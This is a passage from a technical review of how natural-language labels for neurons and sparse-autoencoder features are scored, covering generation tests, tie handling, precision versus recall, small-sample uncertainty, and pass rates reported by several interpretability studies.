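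The printed formula counts only strict wins, so it treats ties as losses, which gives absurd scores for sparse features. A feature that never fires wins no pairs, so its score is $|2 \cdot 0 - 1| = 1$, the best possible. If a feature fires on a share $s$ of the matching texts and on almost none of the controls, its score is about $s$ when ties count as half a win, but about $|2s - 1|$ when they count as losses. The latter score falls to 0 when the feature fires on half of the matching texts and rises again as it fires on fewer.

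The published results suggest that the software handles ties more sensibly than the formula does. Puri and colleagues report low Clarity for the feature misleadingly labeled "belt". Neither sentences about leather belts nor most sentences in the Pile activate this feature, so its Clarity would have been close to 1 if ties counted as losses. The software presumably counts each tie as half a win or does something equivalent. Anyone who implements the score from the formula should do the same.

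When ties count as half, Clarity is nearly the same as the zero-threshold share for most SAE features. Ranking adds little for these features because a matching text with an activation of 0.3 outranks a control at zero just as one with an activation of 6.1 does. Neurons whose activations vary continuously produce few ties, so ranking uses much more of the information in their activations.

### Adding near-miss texts

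Liu and colleagues score the matching texts and the near-misses separately and then combine the results. With $B$ as the set of near-miss texts, they define activation coverage and boundary rejection as

$$\text{Act} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}\mathbf{1}[a(x)>\tau], \qquad \text{Bnd} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\mathbf{1}[a(x)\le\tau],$$

and the input score as their harmonic mean,

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{2\,\text{Act}\cdot\text{Bnd}}{\text{Act}+\text{Bnd}}.$$

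The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values. A feature that never activates has a coverage of 0 and a rejection of 1, and a feature that activates on every input has a coverage of 1 and a rejection of 0. The harmonic mean gives both features a score of 0, whereas an ordinary average would give them 0.5. For a label to pass, coverage and rejection must each reach 0.8.

Suppose ten near-misses for "code locking constructs" include the text about the rusted lock on the shed, which gives 4.6, a line with `thread.start()`, which gives 2.7, and a mention of `package-lock.json`, which gives 0.5. The other seven give 0. With a threshold of zero, coverage and rejection are both 0.7, so the input score is 0.70 and the label fails. If the ten neutral controls had replaced the near-misses, rejection would have been 0.9 and the score 0.79. The near-misses also show the problem with the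 label, because the feature responds more strongly to a lock on a shed than to most of the texts that fit the label.

The result depends on the threshold here too. At a threshold of 4, coverage drops to 0.3, rejection rises to 0.9, and the input score is 0.45. Liu and colleagues describe their threshold as "dynamically computed" for the current label, but they give no formula for it. If it changes with the label, part of the difference between two labels' scores for the same feature may come from the threshold.

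Averaging over many features can give a misleading score. Liu and colleagues average coverage and rejection separately over all features, then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. If one feature is silent on every text and another fires on every text, each has an input score of 0, but their average coverage and rejection are both 0.5, so the combined score is 0.5. Reporting the share of features that pass on both measures avoids this problem.

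### Neurons that use negative values

All of these rules except Clarity assume that a feature responds to its concept with a high value. This is safe for an SAE feature, whose activation can't go below zero. But neurons can take negative values, and these can be large in many recent models, where a neuron's activation is the product of two signals. A neuron might respond to locking code with −5 and stay near 0 on everything else. The label "code locking constructs" would describe it well but still fail, because the maximum over tokens would be some small value from another part of the text instead of the −5.

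Puri and colleagues criticise earlier tests for ignoring neurons that respond to a concept with negative activations, so Clarity takes an absolute value. If the activations on the matching texts are always lower than those on the controls, the fraction of wins is 0, the Gini coefficient is −1, and Clarity is 1. This only helps if reducing each text's token activations to one number preserves the negative values. Taking the largest absolute value in each text, as Puri and colleagues do when they sort natural sentences by activation, keeps strong negative responses but makes them indistinguishable from strong positive ones. A neuron with activations of +5 on locking code and −5 on recipes would appear to fire on both, and a label that mentioned only locking code would seem incomplete.

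The absolute value also slightly inflates the scores of irrelevant labels. Chance alone will push an irrelevant label's Gini coefficient somewhat above or below zero, and taking the absolute value makes the score positive in either case. With ten matching texts, a very large set of controls and few ties, an irrelevant label will have an average Clarity of about 0.15.

It would be cleaner to test each direction separately, once with the neuron's activations and once with their signs reversed, and to give each direction its own label.

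### What a handful of texts can establish

Puri and colleagues put the usual size of a generated test set at 5 to 20 texts, and a different set would have given a different score. For an observed share $\hat{p}$ in $n$ independent texts, a standard 95% interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

$$\frac{\hat{p}+\frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

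The locking feature's 7 out of 10 gives an interval from 0.40 to 0.89 for the true share. Doubling the number of texts narrows the interval only somewhat, since 14 out of 20 gives 0.48 to 0.85. Even 5 out of 5 is compatible with a true share of 0.57. Generated texts are rarely independent, so the real uncertainty is larger than these intervals show.

Choosing between two labels for one feature is just as hard. If one label scores 7 out of 10 and another scores 3 out of 10, the gap may be due to chance, because two equally good labels with ten successes in total would differ by at least this much about 18% of the time.

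Small tests also make the pass mark coarse. When Liu and colleagues lowered the required coverage and rejection from 0.8 to 0.7, the share of features that passed all their tests stayed at 80.0%. When they raised the mark to 0.9, the share fell to 49.6%. This is expected with five texts of each kind, because scores can change only in steps of 0.2. Marks of 0.7 and 0.8 both require four of the five texts, and 0.9 requires all five. A label with a true coverage of only 0.6 would still reach at least 4 out of 5 about a third of the time.

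Averages over many features are far more precise. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested 2,560 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the 95% margins of error on the pass rates were between 1.2 and 1.8 percentage points, small enough to rank most methods of writing labels.

The number of features matters as much as the number of texts. Han and colleagues sampled ten features from each layer. If the features' true scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, which is plausible for a score between 0 and 1, an average over ten features has a margin of error of about ±0.19, however many texts the generator writes. They compared two sets of labels on the same ten features, which removes some of this variation from the comparison between methods. Comparisons between layers don't get this benefit, because each layer has its own ten features.

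## Whether the test measures precision or recall

A label can wrongly include text that does not activate the feature, or leave out text that does. The basic score of the generation test is the share of texts matching the label that activate the feature, so it measures only the first kind of error. Some papers call this share precision and others call it recall or sensitivity, although they all count the same texts.

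### Four kinds of text

EleutherAI's example feature fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a corpus of one million sentences has 60 with "don't stop", 40 with "won't stop", 20 with "didn't stop" and 880 with "stop" in other contexts. The feature fires only on the 100 sentences with "don't stop" or "won't stop". Suppose its label is "*stop* after *don't* or *didn't*", which is partly right. The corpus then divides as follows.

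| | Feature fires | Feature is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text fits the label | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Text does not fit | 40 | 999,880 | 999,920 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The feature fires on 60 of the 80 sentences that fit the label, a share of 0.75. It fires on 100 sentences in total, so the share of those that fit the label is 0.60.

In the generation test, a generator writes sentences that fit the explanation, and running the subject model on them shows which ones activate the neuron. Detection instead selects passages by their activations, which are already recorded.

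Text that makes the neuron fire is easy to find, since a researcher only has to sort the recorded activations. Text that fits the label is much harder to find, because a person or model has to check the corpus against the label, and here only one sentence in 12,500 fits. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) calls this measurement "extremely expensive" when GPT-4 has to simulate the activations. The paper instead replaces English labels with short token patterns containing wildcards, which software can match against a whole corpus. For one feature, the pattern was right 97% of the time when it predicted firing, but it covered only 56% of the cases where the feature fired. The generation test keeps the English label and avoids the search by generating text that fits it.

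### One share, two names

Let $E$ be the test texts that fit the label and $F$ the test texts on which the neuron fires. Huang and colleagues define

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|E\cap F|}{|E|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|E\cap F|}{|F|}.$$

They treat the label as a predictor of the neuron. A Type I error occurs when the label predicts firing but the neuron does not fire, as on "didn't stop". A Type II error occurs when the neuron fires although the label predicts it won't, as on "won't stop". Precision in the example is therefore 0.75 and recall is 0.60. EleutherAI uses the terms the same way and describes its generation test as a measure of precision.

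Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, ask whether a feature fires on all examples of the concept it seems to stand for, such as harmful requests, or only on some. This treats the feature as a detector and the concept as the ground truth, so "didn't stop" is a miss, "won't stop" is a false alarm, and 60 out of 80 is the detector's recall, which statisticians also call sensitivity.

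Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, call the choice between the two views arbitrary. Changing the view swaps false positives with false negatives and leaves true positives and true negatives unchanged, so precision under one view is recall under the other. Their survey includes a 2015 study of image neurons that reported as precision what they list as recall. The term "sensitivity" can also mislead. Paulo and colleagues write that labels based on a feature's strongest examples have higher specificity but lower sensitivity. They use "sensitivity" to mean the share of firing passages that a judge recognises from the label, which corresponds to 60 out of 100, not 60 out of 80.

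The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, avoids the problem. It equals

$$F_1=\frac{2\,|E\cap F|}{|E|+|F|},$$

which stays the same when $E$ and $F$ change places. In the example it is 120/180, or 0.67.

From here on, precision means the share of texts that fit the label which also activate the feature, and recall means the share of texts that activate the feature which also fit the label. Sensitivity refers only to tests that, like Tian and colleagues' test, treat a failure to activate as a fault in the feature rather than the label.

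### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

The same corpus gives these figures for four possible labels.

| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "*stop*" | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| "*stop* after *don't*" | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| "*stop* after *don't* or *didn't*" | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A handful of matching texts is enough to show that "*stop*" is too broad. But "*stop* after *don't*" and the correct label both score ten out of ten, and testing a thousand sentences would not distinguish them. The test only uses texts that match the label, which are in the top row of the table, and the 40 sentences that "*stop* after *don't*" misses are in the bottom row.

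Near-miss texts can cover part of that row, since a generator might well think of "won't stop", but finding unrelated triggers requires a corpus search like Huang and colleagues'. They had GPT-3.5 judge whether each string the search found fits the label. One neuron labelled "color-related words", for example, also fires in a sentence about a woman who opens a bakery.

*SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a model to write labels, gives two recent examples of labels that are too broad. Neuronpedia's label for one feature describes web development instructions, and texts written from it did not activate the feature at all. The paper's own label names the programming language Dart and specific items such as `package:flutter`, and texts written from that label activated the feature strongly. An earlier label for another feature was "third-person singular verbs", when the trigger was the word "Hates"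 in film titles. The written texts are good evidence against both older labels but weaker evidence for the new ones, because a feature that activates strongly on "Hates" could also activate on some other word in a film title.

If a polysemantic neuron fires on two unrelated things and the label names only one, precision can be perfect while recall is poor. Choosing labels by precision alone would favor a label that describes only the neuron's most reliable trigger.

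How much this matters depends on how people use the label. Someone who searches Neuronpedia for a "harmful requests" feature to use as an alarm goes from the label to the activation, and needs precision. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that goes from the activation to the label. It decides whether a text is AI-written and explains the verdict by listing the labels of the features that contributed most. A student accused on the basis of such a list needs the labels to have high recall, because a label that is too narrow can describe something that isn't in the essay. A label that is too broad will at least be true of the essay, although it may not identify what activated the feature.

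### The make-up of the test set

Test sets usually contain far more matching or firing text than ordinary writing does. Let $\pi$ be the share of matching texts in a set, $p$ the share of them that fire the feature, and $q$ the share of the other texts that fire it. Precision is $p$, whatever the value of $\pi$. Recall is

$$\frac{\pi p}{\pi p+(1-\pi)\,q},$$

which rises with $\pi$ even if the label and the feature stay the same.

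For the label "*stop* after *don't*", $p$ is 1 and $q$ is about 0.00004, because the feature fires on 40 of the 999,940 sentences that don't fit. In the corpus, $\pi$ is 0.00006 and recall is 0.60. In a set that is half matching texts and half random controls, the formula gives a recall of 0.99996. If a test used 60 texts of each kind, a "won't stop" sentence would appear in about one run in 400, and the measured recall would be exactly 1 in the rest. A recall calculated from the matching and control texts of a generation test therefore gives almost no information about recall in natural text.

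Detection has the reverse problem, because its designers fix the numbers of firing and silent passages, which inflates precision but doesn't affect recall. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages per feature to compare their methods of writing labels. The label "*stop*" fits all of the firing sentences in the example corpus and 900 of the 999,900 silent ones. Its precision would be 0.999 in a balanced set, compared with 0.10 in the corpus. *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of tests for SAEs, uses four activating and ten random passages per feature, which is less balanced but still far from the natural proportion.

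In principle, a researcher can correct for this by weighting each passage by the number of corpus passages it represents. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that oversampling strongly activating inputs does no harm if the calculation allows for it. But the correction can't supply passages that the sample lacks. With 100 firing and 100 silent sentences from the example corpus, each silent one represents 9,999 others. About 91% of such samples contain no stray "stop", and in those samples the corrected precision of the label "*stop*" is still 1. If one stray "stop" turns up, the corrected precision drops to 0.01. A sample this small can't produce the true value of 0.10.

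A more practical remedy is to add close negatives. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to 50 activating passages and 50 random inactive ones, plus up to 50 inactive passages that activate another feature with a similar direction. The resulting figure still doesn't measure precision in natural text.

The precision from a generation test depends on which matching texts the generator writes, but not on the number of controls. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the label "year 2000 and 2001". If half the test sentences mention each year, precision is 0.5. If "2000" were ten times as common as "2001" in the corpus, the neuron would fire on 10 out of every 11 natural mentions, a precision of 0.91. Both figures are correct, but the even split tests how much of the label's meaning the neuron covers, while the natural split tests how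 often the label would mislead someone reading ordinary text.

Simulation would usually miss this error, as Huang and colleagues point out, because its five random passages would seldom mention "2001".

### Sanity checks on the measures

Oikarinen and colleagues studied which measures detect labels that are too broad or too narrow. They described every evaluation with two lists of numbers, one for how strongly the neuron responds to each input and one for whether the input fits the label. This let them compare 18 measures, covering methods from 19 studies of image and language models.

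The first example uses an imaginary neuron that fires on pets and a test set of six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, while "dog" has a recall of 0.67 and a precision of 1. Only "pet" scores 1 on both.

The two sanity checks apply this idea to neurons whose correct labels are known. The missing labels test randomly marks half of the inputs that fit the correct label as not fitting, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra labels test marks random additional inputs as fitting until the number has doubled, which imitates a label that is too broad. A sound measure should give the altered label a lower score. A measure passes if the score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons, both in experiments and in calculations for ideal neurons. The experimental results below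 are averages over eight settings, two of which use GPT-2 models.

| Measure | Score falls when labels are missing | Score falls when there are extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 46% of neurons | 99.8% of neurons |
| Difference between mean activations | 60% | 99% |
| Inverse AUC | 53% | 100% |
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 88% | 60% |
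| Correlation, uniform sample | 99% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 94% | 99.8% |

In the missing labels test, precision falls for about half of the neurons because randomly removing labels is as likely to raise it as to lower it. For an ideal neuron, precision doesn't change.

The upper three rows cover most of the scores in use for generation tests. Oikarinen and colleagues note that Singh and colleagues' gap between average responses is close to the difference between means. Inverse AUC is the chance that a random matching text has a higher activation than a random control, with ties counting as half. Puri and colleagues' Clarity rescales the same quantity to run from −1 to 1 and takes the absolute value, so it has the same weakness. Liu and colleagues' combination of coverage and rejection would do no better with ordinary controls, and it improves on the other scores only to the extent that the near-misses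 happen to include what the label left out.

Detection's balanced accuracy and the top-and-random correlation that OpenAI used for simulation both fail the opposite check. The same problem arises when people rate a label against only the most strongly activating inputs. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) criticises earlier human studies for measuring only recall in this way, and uses the correlation over all inputs instead.

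Most of these failures come from rarity. Suppose an ideal feature fires on a share $\gamma$ of all texts, and a label covers a random half of them and nothing else. Precision is 1. Of the texts that don't fit the label, a share $(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma/2)$ are silent. The average of these two figures, which Oikarinen and colleagues call inverse balanced accuracy, falls short of a perfect score by

$$\frac{\gamma}{2(2-\gamma)}.$$

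A label that misses half of the feature's behaviour loses 0.17 if the feature fires on half of all texts, but only 0.00025 if it fires on one text in a thousand. Most SAE features fire even less often. F1 drops by a third in both cases because it ignores texts that neither fit the label nor activate the feature.

Passing both checks is not enough to make a measure good, and Oikarinen and colleagues treat it only as a minimum requirement. The correct labels in their tests are mostly object classes or single tokens, which are simpler than many SAE labels. But the effect of rarity follows from the formulas, so it probably applies to SAE features too.

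Precision does better in another of their experiments. They scored every neuron against a long list of candidate labels and checked whether the correct pairs ranked highest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing scores about 0. Precision scored 0.80, F1 0.81, recall 0.67 and correlation over a uniform sample 0.88. Most of the wrong candidates described something unrelated, and these are easy to rule out using precision. Precision is less reliable when a wrong label is a narrower version of the right one.

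Oikarinen and colleagues advise against relying on generated inputs alone. They suggest either measuring precision on generated texts and recall on existing ones, as Huang and colleagues do, or having a second model judge whether each text in the whole dataset fits the label. The first option takes little computation, but the resulting F1 score combines precision and recall from different texts, so it is not the F1 for any single set of texts. There is also good reason to report precision and recall separately, because two labels with the same combined score may need opposite corrections, one by adding a condition and the other by removing one.

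## How labels with high scores do on the test

If simulation and detection seldom catch labels that are too broad, some labels with excellent scores should fail when a generator writes new text from them. Several research groups have tested this and found that many labels fail. Published success rates range from 9% to 90%, and much of that spread comes from how each group ran the test.

### The best labels in GPT-2 XL

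*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* was the first study of this kind and is still the one that focuses most directly on high-scoring labels. Roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons had GPT-4 labels with simulation scores of at least 0.8, which put those labels in about the top 0.6%. In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested a random sample of 300 of these neurons. They measured precision on sentences that GPT-3.5 wrote from each label, and recall on corpus text that made the neuron fire.

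The labels had an average precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.56. On average, the neuron failed to fire on more than a third of the examples that fit its label, and half of the examples that made it fire did not fit. When the researchers paired the labels with random neurons instead, F1 was 0.00, so the labels contain real information. The zero also shows that the low threshold for firing did not produce successes by chance, because a neuron that was above zero on most text would have fired on some of the sentences written for another neuron's label.

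Vague wording can't explain all of the failures. One neuron is labelled "the word 'most' and words related to comparison". It fires in a sentence describing a lottery as "a singular event for most people", but not on "most" in "She is the most talented artist in the group", where the word makes a comparison. It also fires in a sentence about palpable hostility that doesn't contain "most". Another neuron, labelled "years, specifically four-digit years", fires on 1959 but not on 2003, and also fires in a sentence about revamping a website.

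A third neuron, labelled "days of the week", fires on "Wednesday" in the middle of one sentence but does not fire on "Thursday" at the start of another. This is weaker evidence against the label, because the first word of a text has no context before it. GPT-3.5 had instructions to avoid putting the word first, but the word comes first in three of the eight cases printed in the paper where a neuron does not fire.

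Within this group of 300, labels with higher simulation scores did not have higher F1 scores. The correlation between the two was −0.1, with a 95% interval from about −0.21 to 0.01. All 300 simulation scores lie between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation shrinks when the range is this narrow. If the two measures had a correlation of 0.5 across all neurons, and both followed a normal distribution, the correlation within the top 0.6% would be only about 0.17. Even that is unlikely here, because it lies outside the interval. So the order of the labels within the top group doesn't seem to predict F1. These data can't show whether a label that scores 0.8 is better than one that scores 0.2, because Huang and colleagues had no labels that scored 0.2.

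They also checked whether several neurons with similar labels would do better together. A linear classifier trained on the activations of 16 such neurons reached an F1 of 0.73. One trained the same way on 16 random neurons from a layer reached 0.69, so most of the improvement came from using more neurons and training a classifier. They also tested causal effect by swapping activations between prompts. On most tasks, the neurons with the highest-scoring labels changed the model's output no more than random neurons did.

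### How a wrong label can score perfectly

Huang and colleagues explain the gap between the two tests with a short calculation. Take their imaginary neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the label "year 2000 and 2001". The five top passages in its simulation test all contain "2000", so a good simulator predicts every peak correctly. Only a passage with "2001" can expose the error, and it has to turn up among the five random ones. If a share $p$ of the texts in the corpus mention 2001, the chance of at least one such passage is

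$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p.$$

When $p$ is 0.1%, the chance is about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, a label with a precision of 0.5 can get a perfect score.

If anything, the calculation overstates simulation's ability to catch a wrong label, because a single counterexample lowers the correlation only slightly. Suppose that every passage has 64 tokens and that the neuron fires equally strongly on one token in each of the five top passages. If the simulator predicts these five peaks but wrongly adds a sixth at "2001" in a random passage, the score falls from 1 to about 0.91, which would still have put the neuron in Huang and colleagues' top group. Three of the five random passages would have to mention 2001 to bring the score below 0.8. If 0.1% of passages mention 2001, that happens about once in a hundred million draws of five passages.

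Adding random text is a slow remedy. A tester would need about 3,000 random passages for a 95% chance of finding even one mention of 2001. A generator gets the year from the label. If it chose between the two years at random for each sentence, the chance that ten sentences would all miss 2001 would be about one in a thousand.

This argument covers labels that are too broad, but it doesn't explain the recall of 0.50, which reflects text that activates the neuron without fitting the label. That recall is probably low partly because the two tests measure different strengths of activation. OpenAI said only that a label scoring above 0.8 accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior", while Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero. A label that is right about the strongest activations and wrong about the weaker ones will have a high simulation score and a low recall,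 and both figures will be correct.

### The same test on SAE features

In July 2024, EleutherAI published the first results from the generation test on SAE features, which researchers had hoped would be easier to label than neurons. Llama 3 70B wrote ten texts for each of 300 feature labels from a GPT-2 SAE with about 131,000 features. EleutherAI reported that a "significant fraction" of the labels did not lead to text that activated the feature. It charted the distribution but gave no exact rate, so the result is best treated as an early warning. The group already doubted how well detection and fuzzing measure precision when the passages that don't activate the feature are random, and it proposed the generation test as a direct measure. It suggested that the failures could come from a weak generator or from labels that leave out context the feature needs.

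In 2025, Han and colleagues scored the same labels on both prediction and generation. GPT-5 wrote the labels using Neuronpedia's method, for ten random features in each of four layers of three models, or 120 features in all. For Qwen3-4B, the features came from transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict an MLP block's output from its input. "Predictive accuracy" is a simulation score on held-out passages with high, medium and low activations. "Generative accuracy" is the share of newly written sentences that activate the feature above half of its known maximum. Each cell in the table lists predictive accuracy first, then generative accuracy.

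| Model | Layer 3 | Layer 7 | Layer 11 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.62 / 0.26 | 0.60 / 0.57 | 0.67 / 0.30 | 0.52 / 0.12 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.68 / 0.22 | 0.64 / 0.25 | 0.65 / 0.12 | 0.65 / 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.68 / 0.75 | 0.65 / 0.30 | 0.70 / 0.36 | 0.64 / 0.28 |

Predictive accuracy ranges from 0.52 to 0.70 and averages 0.64, while generative accuracy ranges from 0.09 to 0.75 and averages 0.30. The gap between the averages means little, because predictive accuracy is a correlation and generative accuracy is a share of sentences. Across all twelve cells, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.26, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few points. In layer 3, for example, the labels for Qwen3-4B and Gemma 2 2B have the same predictive accuracy, 0.68, but sentences written from the Gemma labels succeed more than three times as often.

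Each cell covers only ten features, so no single cell is reliable. But with the same assumed spread of 0.3 between features, the average over all 120 has a margin of error of about 0.05, so sampling error does not explain the low average.

One label for Qwen3-4B shows how such a failure happens. It describes English negative contractions with "n't", but Han and colleagues found that the feature fires on "can't" and has zero activation on "won't" and "don't". Contractions with "n't" are uncommon enough in random passages that a simulator using this label would seldom make a visible mistake. A generator writing examples of negative contractions will produce "won't" and "don't" almost at once, which exposes the error.

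### Choosing labels by their simulation score

In 2025, Puri and colleagues tested whether labels with higher simulation scores do better on the same generation test, which the evidence above does not show. They sampled 1,000 neurons from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and used labels that Transluce, a non-profit research lab, had published with simulation scores. They compared the top tenth by simulation score with the whole sample. The top tenth had only marginally higher Clarity, the score that compares generated matching texts with ordinary sentences. On existing text, neurons in the top tenth responded slightly more reliably to the concept in their label, but their strong activations were less often limited to that concept.

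However, Transluce had already filtered these labels by producing several candidates for each neuron and keeping the one with the best simulation score. Its labelling model had also trained on labels that did well on simulation. This removed most of the weakest labels before Puri and colleagues made their comparison, which narrowed the range of scores much as Huang and colleagues' cutoff of 0.8 did. A sample that included bad labels might have shown a larger difference.

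Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) compared labels made with and without that selection for 2,560 neurons from the same model. They tested Transluce's labels, which were selected, against ones that GPT-4o mini wrote in a single attempt from the passages that activated each neuron most strongly. A label passes their test if the neuron's average activation is higher on sentences that match the label than on unrelated ones. The single-attempt labels passed for 85.6% of neurons and Transluce's for 89.8%. The margins of error are 1.4 and 1.2 points, so the improvement is probably real. Some of it may come from Transluce's labelling model rather than the selection, since the two sets of labels differ in both. Even if selection accounts for the whole improvement, it removed less than a third of the failures.

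Together, the two studies suggest that choosing labels by simulation score helps a little, as we would expect from the sampling argument. Simulation can reject a label unrelated to the neuron, because such a label does not predict the activation peaks in the top passages. But it is poor at distinguishing a correct label from one that is slightly too broad.

### Pass rates for neurons and SAE features

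An 86% or 90% pass rate seems hard to reconcile with Han and colleagues' average of 0.30. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested SAE features, which had much lower pass rates. The table compares their results for two kinds of label. The usual kind is written from the passages that activate a feature most strongly. For the other kind, GPT-4o mini was given only the tokens that the neuron or feature most promotes or suppresses in the model's output. Some of the SAEs take the output of an MLP block as input, and others take the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output.

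| What the labels describe | Pass rate, labels from activating passages | Pass rate, labels from output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 85.6% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, residual-stream SAE features | 56.6% | 50.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP SAE features | 50.4% | 20.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP SAE features | 56.4% | 20.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual-stream SAE features | 30.3% | 18.2% |
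| GPT-2 small, three kinds of SAE feature | 41.3% to 43.8% | 6.9% to 23.0% |

Neurons look far easier to label than SAE features, which were invented to replace them, at least partly because this rule lets an irrelevant label pass about half the time for many neurons and hardly ever for an SAE feature. If every bad label for a neuron had a 50% chance of passing, a pass rate of 85.6% would mean that only about 71% of labels pass on merit. For the labels from output tokens, the same correction lowers 71.2% to about 42%.

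After the correction, neurons are still ahead when the labels come from activating passages, though by much less. With labels from output tokens, they fall behind the residual-stream features of Gemma 2 2B. The neurons also come from a different model, the Instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B, while the SAE features come from the base version. Within one layer of Gemma 2 2B, Puri and colleagues also found neurons ahead for labels from activating passages, with an average Clarity of 0.67 against 0.57 for SAE features. Some of the difference is probably real, but the raw figures of 86% and 30% greatly exaggerate it.

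Pass rates also vary widely among SAE features. In Llama 3.1 8B, labels for MLP features passed almost twice as often as labels for residual-stream features, although the same method produced both. In Gemma 2 2B, labels for residual-stream features passed slightly more often. A pass rate for SAE features is therefore not very meaningful unless we know which model and which part of it the features come from.

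### Features that are supposed to detect reasoning

Some labels rest on another kind of statistical evidence. To find features that represent reasoning, researchers often run a model on worked solutions and on ordinary text, then pick the features whose activations differ most. The label "reasoning" starts with a good score because the feature was chosen for separating the two collections. But worked solutions also have their own vocabulary, so a feature that fires on "wait" or "let" would separate the collections too.

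In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to tell the two explanations apart. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they took the 100 features that differed most between reasoning and ordinary text. In their main models, the average difference was between 0.68 and 1.04 standard deviations, a medium to large effect.

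Researchers first took the tokens that most strongly activate each "reasoning" feature and inserted a few of them into ordinary web text. Across the combinations tested, between 45% and 90% of the features became more active. These figures include small effects, and each feature was classified by whichever way of inserting the tokens had the strongest effect. Even counting only large shifts, of at least 0.8 standard deviations, the share was between 23% and 66% for the main models.

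The features that resisted this treatment were then tested on text written by Gemini 3 Pro. The model was given the tokens and passages that activated each feature most, and it proposed what the feature might really detect. It then wrote texts that contained the suspected pattern but no reasoning, much like the near-miss texts in other generation tests. It also paraphrased the reasoning passages that had activated the feature most, keeping the argument but changing the wording. A non-reasoning text counted as a counterexample if the feature's activation rose above half of its maximum on the reasoning samples, and a paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum.

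Ma and colleagues tested 248 features in this way. They classified none as a genuine reasoning feature, and they concluded with high confidence that 236 were responding to something else. Many fired on the opening phrases of a plan, such as "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out". Others fired on formal set-ups such as "We are given". Both kinds of phrase are common in worked solutions but require no reasoning.

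The result of zero out of 248 isn't comparable to the failure rates in the other studies, because this procedure searches for exceptions. Gemini had data on where each feature fired and up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and it could stop once it had three of each kind. It also made the final classification. A feature that fired on 95% of reasoning texts and 5% of other texts might well have failed, even though its label would be good by the standards of GPT-2 XL. The paraphrases have a milder version of the same problem. They start from the passages with the highest activations, so almost any rewording will lower the activation somewhat. But a fall to less than 5% of the maximum is much larger than this effect is likely to produce.

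The result is therefore strong evidence that none of these features fires only on reasoning, but weaker evidence of how often their labels would mislead a reader. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that a model might represent reasoning through many features together, which a test of single features would miss.

### Why the rates differ so much

The rule for success has a large effect, and *SAEExplainer* (2026) makes it possible to see how large. For two layers in each of three models, the paper applies both Han and colleagues' half-maximum rule and Gur-Arieh and colleagues' comparison of means to the same labels. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the test texts, and the published percentages fit a sample of 300 features per layer. The features all come from residual-stream SAEs, and their labels are available on Neuronpedia. These are the averages over the six layers:

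| Model that wrote the labels | Texts above half the maximum | Labels that pass the comparison of means |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 57% |
| GPT-5 | 41% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43% | 68% |

The same labels score 25 to 30 points differently depending on the rule. A feature that fires weakly on a few matching sentences and never on the unrelated ones passes the comparison of means but contributes nothing under the half-maximum rule. The difference in rules alone could explain most of the apparent conflict between Han and colleagues' 0.30 and Gur-Arieh and colleagues' 57% for Gemma 2 2B. The rule may also affect which labeller scores higher. Claude's labels score slightly higher than GPT-5's under the half-maximum rule and slightly lower under the comparison of means, although differences of two or three points could be chance.

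Using a stronger model than GPT-4o mini to write the labels also raises the pass rate, by 11 to 16 points. Chance differences in wording probably don't explain this gain, because labels written with the same method tend to pass about equally often. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote new labels for 1,080 features using Neuronpedia's method, the published labels passed 46% of the time and the new ones 48%. A study that uses Neuronpedia's older default labels will therefore find more failures than one that uses labels from a recent model, even for the same features.

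Layers differ by at least as much. Under the half-maximum rule, GPT-4o mini's labels succeed with 38% of the texts in one of the two layers tested in Gemma 2 27B and with 16% in the other. With 300 features in each layer, sampling error can't explain the gap. The twelve cells in Han and colleagues' table vary even more, but each cell covers only ten features, so some of that variation is certainly noise. No simple trend with depth holds across the studies. Puri and colleagues, for instance, found a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B harder to label than the layers on either side.

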